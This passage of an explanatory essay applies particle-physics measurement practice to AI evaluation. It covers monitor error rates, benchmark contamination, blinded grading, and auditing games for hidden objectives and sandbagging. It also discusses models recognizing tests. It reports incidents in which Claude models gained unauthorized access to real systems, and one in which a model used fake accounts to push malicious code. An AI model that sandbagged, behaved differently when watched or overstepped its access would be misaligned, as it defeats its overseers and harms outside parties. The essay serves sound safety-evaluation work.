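Benchmark results have been disappointing. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a collection of image-recognition tasks whose test images come from a different environment than the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs. No method beat well-tuned ordinary training by more than one point on average. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists average accuracy over six of the datasets, with ordinary training at 70.9 percent and IRM at 70.6. The best method listed, at 71.8, was CORAL, which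 makes statistics of the network's internal features match across environments.

In one of the six datasets, which consists of colored digits, the relationship between color and the right answer changes across environments. IRM should remove this kind of misleading clue, but it scored 52.0 percent, compared with 51.5 for ordinary training and 50 for guessing. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) still treats the DomainBed result as the field's pivotal finding, and *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) notes that later work found cases where invariance methods fail.

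These benchmarks set a harder task than the one physicists have. When CMS trained its tau tagger to ignore differences between simulation and data, it used real collisions from the population where it would apply the tagger. DomainBed's methods are trained without data from the test environment, and have to use differences among the training environments to predict what will change next. Physicists also know which variable the classifier's output should not depend on, and can check the result in control regions. They accept a less accurate classifier in return for a background they can predict, whereas DomainBed measures only accuracy.

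An AI developer is in a position more like the physicists' when they know that a particular variable, such as the user's language, should not matter. Training a monitor to have similar false-alarm rates in every language could be worthwhile even if its average accuracy does not improve, but the developer would still need labels in each language to check those rates. Ghosh and Nachman's warning also applies here, because training a system to give consistent results across the available environments removes visible disagreement but may not reduce the error in a new environment.

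### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabeled outputs from a deployed system are plentiful, but *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that they are not enough to estimate accuracy without assumptions about the kind of shift.

Suppose 1 percent of outputs in an earlier test were bad and the monitor, with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, flagged 1.89 percent. In use, it suddenly flags twice as many, 3.78 percent. At least three explanations fit:

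- Bad outputs have become more common but look the same as before. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives 3.1 percent.
- The mix of inputs has changed, but flagged and unflagged outputs are each bad as often as before. About 48 percent of flagged outputs were bad in the test, so the share of bad outputs is now 1.9 percent.
- A new kind of harmless output sets off the monitor, and the share of bad outputs is still 1 percent.

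The number of flags is the same under each explanation, so it cannot distinguish them. Other features of the outputs might help, but each method of using them requires its own assumption. Popordanoska and colleagues assume label shift, which lets them estimate how far a model's stated probabilities are from its actual accuracy by reweighting old labeled data. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the class shares and a few input features to change together, but not everything at once. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) extends the impossibility result to methods that output a set of possible labels for each case, with a guarantee that the set contains the true label at a stated rate for every class. If the shift is unrestricted, labeled old data and unlabeled new data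 cannot support a useful guarantee of this kind.

Assumptions that hold in an artificial test may fail in practice. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies LLM judges that state the probability that an answer is correct. When the task changes, a judge may still rank answers well while its probabilities become unusable. Reweighting old data worked for shifts the researchers constructed but failed between naturally different tasks. They trace this failure to the text features used for the weights.

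A few hundred new labels can distinguish between explanations that millions of unlabeled outputs leave open. In the example with three explanations, between 24 and 74 percent of the flagged outputs are bad, depending on which explanation is true, so reading 100 of them would usually be enough to choose. Physicists have the same problem with the scores of real events. If the scores differ from simulation, they know something is wrong, but they need a sample of known composition to find out which rate has changed.

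### Where the physicists' conditions fail

The formulas in this section work the same way for jets and for chatbot answers. But physicists can trust the inputs to these formulas because of several conditions that many AI deployments lack.

Physicists have a detailed simulator. Some of its predicted mistag rates are wrong by up to 50 percent, but it supplies labels, predicts how an unobserved signal would look, and lets them test a whole analysis on data with known answers. An AI developer can build a realistic copy of a software environment, but there is no comparable simulator of the AI system's users. Language models that stand in for people are too uniform. *CogGym* (2026) compares the spread of repeated answers from models with the spread among human participants. GPT-5.2 showed 72 percent of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38 percent and Claude Opus 10 percent. In a test reported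 by *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave consistent answers to differently worded versions of a question about 85 percent of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. A monitor tested on simulated users would therefore receive fewer unusual requests than real users make, and its measured error rates could be too low.

The laws that govern particles do not change, so a shift in a bottom-quark tagger's performance comes from the detector, the beams or the software, and physicists can remeasure the tagger for each period of data. In AI systems, users change what they ask for, companies update models and rules, and attackers look for whatever a monitor misses. Some AI models also recognize when they are being tested. Dobi and colleagues deal with ordinary drift by checking continuously against human labels, but that works only if the labels arrive faster than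 the conditions change, and an attacker who finds a way past a monitor may need only an afternoon to exploit it.

Physicists also know most of the processes that produce their background. They can collect pure samples of many of these processes because they can use physical laws to label the events, as they use the Z boson's mass to identify electrons. Some AI tasks have an equivalent, such as programs that must pass tests or proofs that software can check. For most others, the labels come from human judgment, and people disagree. Dobi and colleagues found that most false alarms in their system are borderline cases and few are clearly harmless content. Part of the measured error rate therefore reflects where the written policy separates harmful from harmless content. Nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system's output can be bad, so there may be no sample for measuring how often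 a classifier detects an unfamiliar kind of bad output.

The last difference is how the result is used. A physicist wants to know how many events passed a selection, and one misclassified event changes the count by only one. For someone who relies on an AI system, a single wrong output may be all that matters, even if the estimate of the average error rate is accurate.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show in *Humanity's First Exam* how far average accuracy and consistency can differ. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for people, written in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Given several tries, all five succeeded on every group, so they had the necessary ability but did not use it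 every time. These percentages don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the questions from ones that at least one model had already gotten wrong.

Small error rates also accumulate when an AI agent takes many steps. An agent that gets each step right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. An agent with the same average accuracy per step, but whose mistakes tend to occur together, will complete more tasks without a mistake and make several mistakes in others.

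Very rare failures are hard to rule out by sampling. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find none bad, they can conclude with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one in 1,000 are bad. A system that produces a million outputs a day could still produce almost 1,000 bad ones daily. To show with the same confidence that it produces fewer than one a day, people would have to check about three million randomly chosen outputs and find none bad, and the system and its users would have to stay the same during the check.

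## Applying blinding and planted signals to AI evaluation

Even a very large sample of outputs can mislead if the developer or the model has adapted to the test. Physicists only have to keep people from doing this, because collisions do not know that anyone is studying them. A language model may have seen the questions in training, or it may recognize a test and behave differently from usual. The physicists' forms of blinding still have counterparts in AI evaluation, but none fits perfectly:

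| In physics | In AI evaluation | Weakest point of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the signal region | Keeping test questions private | Evaluators use the same questions many times |
| Fixing the method before unblinding | Fixing the analysis plan before the test | Unexpected behavior may need a new analysis |
| Adding a secret offset to the result | Not telling graders which model they grade | A model's style may give it away |
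| Planting fake signals | Training models with known flaws | Natural flaws may be easier or harder to find |

### Private test sets

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its questions appear in a model's training data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for benchmark questions in large collections of web text of the kind developers train on. In a collection that ends in 2022, 27.7 percent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, counted as contaminated, as did 32.6 percent of those in the science test ARC-Challenge.

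These shares don't measure how much scores rose, because a model may learn little from a question it has seen once. Suppose a model answers 70 percent of new questions and 90 percent of leaked ones. If 27.7 percent have leaked, it scores 75.5 percent, which is 5.5 points too high.

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the effect of much heavier contamination. A small model trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six entire benchmarks averaged 53.3 percent on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5 percent for the same model trained on 15,000 clean examples. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2 percent but still did worse than the contaminated one on two of the six benchmarks.

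The effect depends on when the leak happens. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that adding test questions late in training raised scores less than the developers had expected and did not produce perfect scores. If the questions leak earlier, a model seems able to memorize them completely.

Developers cannot recognize contamination from their usual training measurements. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that training error falls and benchmark scores rise, just as they would if the model had really improved. Developers can tell contamination from real improvement by withholding some versions of the questions, or by writing new ones after collecting the training data.

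Evaluators can also compare a model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on paraphrases. If the model scores 75 percent on the originals and 69 percent on equally difficult paraphrases, it has probably seen the originals. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) applies a refined version of this comparison to 47 public models. Contamination had raised their scores by similar amounts, so it rarely changed their ranking.

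That is reassuring for choosing between models, but less so for checking whether a model has passed a fixed safety threshold. If contamination adds 5 points to every model's score on a test of refusing harmful requests, the ranking is still right, but every model looks safer than it is.

A private test set prevents this kind of leak, much as a hidden box keeps physicists from tuning their thresholds to the events inside. But physicists open the box once, after fixing the method, while a developer may run the same private test on every new version. The best score then tends to be too high, even if no question has leaked. Suppose 20 versions would each answer 70 percent of all possible questions correctly. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.4 points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 2.7 points too high on average if the errors are independent. The actual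 bias is usually smaller because versions of one model tend to fail on the same questions.

If a model runs on its developer's computers, even a private test reveals its questions to the developer the first time someone runs it. Outsiders must then rely on the developer's promise not to train on those questions.

### Fixed plans and blinded graders

Evaluators can commit to an analysis plan before a test, as physicists do. The plan would specify the prompts, the number of tries, the grader and its instructions, the rules for discarding failed runs, and the result that would count as a failure. The choice of grader can move a score by several points, so without a plan evaluators could try several graders and keep the one that gives the answer they hoped for.

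The more options researchers choose from, the more luck tends to inflate the score of the best one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models recognize tests. They gave each model a transcript and asked it up to five questions about whether the conversation came from a test. For each model, they chose the set of questions that worked best, out of 21,699 possible sets drawn from 20 candidate questions. To guard against luck, they made the choice on a fifth of the transcripts and checked it on others, the same precaution as cross-training in a collider search. Their main results cover all the transcripts, including the fifth used for choosing, so they are probably slightly too high.

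A fixed plan works better for a measurement than for a search for unknown misbehavior, because in a search evaluators have to follow up whatever looks odd. For such a search, they could borrow the two-stage strategy that ATLAS uses for general searches. They would explore one batch of transcripts freely, write down a definition of the misbehavior they found, and then count it in a fresh batch.

A plan also needs a definite claim to test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute.

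Hiding the model's identity from graders works like the secret sign in the KTeV experiment. Graders can see that model A did better than model B, but not whether this is the result they wanted. This blinding takes little effort and works well for short answers. In longer answers, the style may reveal the model, or influence a grader who doesn't recognize it.

Li and colleagues found such an influence when six models judged how much one another's transcripts from real use looked like tests. Transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 looked least like tests to every judge, by an average of 0.155 on a scale from 0 to 1. This was mainly due to how the models write rather than favoritism, since the judges treated their own family's transcripts almost the same as other transcripts. The judges were not grading quality, but writing style could also skew quality scores. Evaluators can check whether blinding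 has worked by asking the graders to guess which model wrote each answer.

### Planted flaws

LIGO's planted signal showed that its teams could find a gravitational wave. AI researchers run a similar test called an auditing game, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and another team tries to find it. In a 2025 game from Anthropic, the flaw was a hidden objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a later game about models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Training the models further on a correct demonstration of the task restored the underperforming ones to full performance, but it sometimes improved the others too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been deliberately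 underperforming.

The game needed honest models to measure false alarms as well as detections, because an auditor who reports a flaw in every model will find all the planted ones.

Researchers have also planted contamination. To find the smallest leak that the comparison with paraphrases can detect, the leaderboard study used 74 versions of the language model Llama 2 with known training histories. Some had trained on a benchmark's test questions, others on paraphrases of them, and some had made only one pass through the data. A control group had trained only on questions meant for training, so the method should find no contamination there. This is a closure test with and without a signal, and it establishes the method's detection limit.

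Auditing games rarely include that many models, so their estimates of detection rates are rough. If auditors find 8 of 10 planted flaws, the 95 percent interval for their detection rate runs from 44 to 97 percent. They would have to find 29 out of 29 to show with 95 percent confidence that they detect more than 90 percent of such flaws.

Even a precise detection rate applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw in a short final stage of training, and it may leave clearer traces than one that developed gradually. The difference between early and late contamination suggests that timing matters, so a detector calibrated on models that saw the test questions at the end of training may perform differently on models that saw them at the beginning.

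But planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, one team tried to make the other fail, whereas a flaw that arises by accident need not be hidden. The detection rate in a game is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for natural flaws. Physicists have the same difficulty when they apply a scale factor measured on one population of jets to another. Planting several kinds of flaw would at least show how much the detection rate varies.

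Auditors in a game also know that there is probably something to find, whereas LIGO's teams knew only that someone might have planted a signal. To measure how well routine audits work, a developer would have to add flawed models to them without telling the auditors.

Known flaws that arose naturally offer another check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had overlooked.

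Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this first stage flagged. The scan found all four incidents again and no others of similar severity. This is useful evidence about natural cases, but there are only four of them. A scan that detects half of all such incidents would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding all four. All four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they provide little evidence about whether the scan would detect incidents that look different.

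### When the model recognizes the test

The classifiers that treated LHCb's control decays differently did so because people had designed or selected them to pass a test. A language model can recognize a test by itself, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which of the two each one came from. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

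Li and colleagues repeated the measurement in 2026 with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best:

| Models | AUC, from oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

The newest models in the table, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already have successors, which may be even better at recognizing tests.

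Part of the AUC may reflect the choice of transcripts. In the collection, 76 percent of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56 percent of the transcripts from real use, and the rest were agents' work. A model that guessed "test" for every chat and "real use" for all agents' work would reach an AUC of 0.60. The models scored much higher, but they could have got some of the answers right without detecting anything specific to tests.

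An AUC also gives a minimum for how differently a model could behave in tests and in real use. At some threshold, the difference between the share of tests it flags and the share of real conversations it flags must be at least

1 − √[2(1 − AUC)].

If a model that can tell tests from real conversations with an AUC of 0.89 misbehaved in every conversation it did not take for a test, misbehavior would be at least 53 percentage points more common in real conversations than in tests. This figure describes what the ability would make possible, and a model may never use it this way.

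Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound on how often models recognize tests unprompted, because a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to notice one on its own. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Models' written reasoning gives a lower bound on how often they notice a test, since they may notice one without mentioning it. Li and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs of some tests. They also cite Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share rose from 20 to 80 percent during training.

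Researchers can also look inside a model for a distinction between tests and real use. They record its internal activity while it reads prompts and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports AUCs above 0.7 for all six open models examined. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) says that models may easily recognize current tests for deception as artificial.

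A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model acts on it. Li and colleagues report that other researchers have strengthened or suppressed these internal signals and found that safety-relevant behavior changed. So in at least some models, recognizing a test affects the result.

A test can understate a risk if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching, or overstate it if the model behaves badly because it thinks that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

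A 2026 case shows how hard it is to interpret a good evaluation result. In a security exercise, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested.

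A simple calculation shows why the test result alone cannot settle this. Let a be the probability that a model recognizes the test and b the rate at which it misbehaves when it does not. If it never misbehaves when it recognizes the test, the observed rate is

(1 − a) × b.

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 20 percent of test runs and a newer one in 2 percent. The newer model may never recognize the test and have a true rate of 2 percent. Or it may recognize the test in 90 percent of runs, behave well in those, and misbehave in 20 percent of the rest, as the older model does. More runs would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but would not distinguish these explanations. To do that, evaluators need to measure separately how often the model recognizes the test, or use a test it cannot recognize.

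### Tests drawn from real use

Making tests more realistic can make them harder for models to recognize. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated workplace in which the model acts as a coding agent inside an AI company. AISI built it on Petri, a testing program from Anthropic, because models could recognize existing tests too easily.

Evaluators can also start from real conversations. In 2025, Williams, Raymond and Carroll of OpenAI proposed a method that removes the last answer from a real conversation and has an unreleased model write a new one. The user's request is genuine, and evaluators can see before release how the model would have responded.

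If the test conversations were a random sample of the conversations the model will have in use, the model could not recognize a test, and its misbehavior rate would be the same in both apart from random error. Real conversations from the past only approximate such a sample, because the earlier answers come from another model. Li and colleagues found that the other model's style still affected how test-like a transcript looked. When they replaced up to nine messages at the end of each conversation, the original model still accounted for 8 to 11 percent of the variation in scores, with no steady decline as they replaced more.

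The method also has limits that better imitation would not remove. A conversation stops after the new answer, because the real user never saw it and cannot reply. An agent needs files and websites that respond to its actions, so evaluators have to simulate them, and the model may notice the simulation. People may also use a more capable model for tasks that do not appear in old conversations. And if a harmful opportunity arises once in a million conversations, a sample of 10,000 will probably not contain one. Evaluators then have to construct the situation, which may again look unrealistic.

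Labeled samples from current use avoid the first two of these problems because the user and the surroundings are real, but they can reveal a failure only after it has happened.

### What a clean result is worth

In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

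The review was limited because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and because Anthropic could have vetoed publication. However, Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, in part because its tests found none. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that taking a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence against it assumes that models are unlikely to misbehave in secret.

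How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on the detection rate. If π is the probability of a flaw before the audit and d the audit's detection rate, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd),

assuming that the audit never raises a false alarm. Suppose π is 10 percent. An audit that detects 90 percent of such flaws reduces the probability to 1.1 percent, but one that detects 20 percent reduces it only to 8.2 percent. Both audits produce the same clean report. If nobody has measured d, a reader cannot tell how much has been learned. Physicists who find no new particle likewise need the efficiency of their selection before they can say what they have ruled out.

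Planted flaws can be used to estimate d, with the uncertainties described above. Finding 8 of 10 planted flaws would leave the probability of a flaw between 0.3 and 5.8 percent, even if natural flaws were exactly as easy to find.

Running several audits helps only if they fail for different reasons. Three independent audits that each detect half of all flaws would reduce the 10 percent probability to 1.4 percent. If a model recognizes all three as tests and hides the same flaw each time, the probability stays at 5.3 percent after the second and third audits, the same as after the first.
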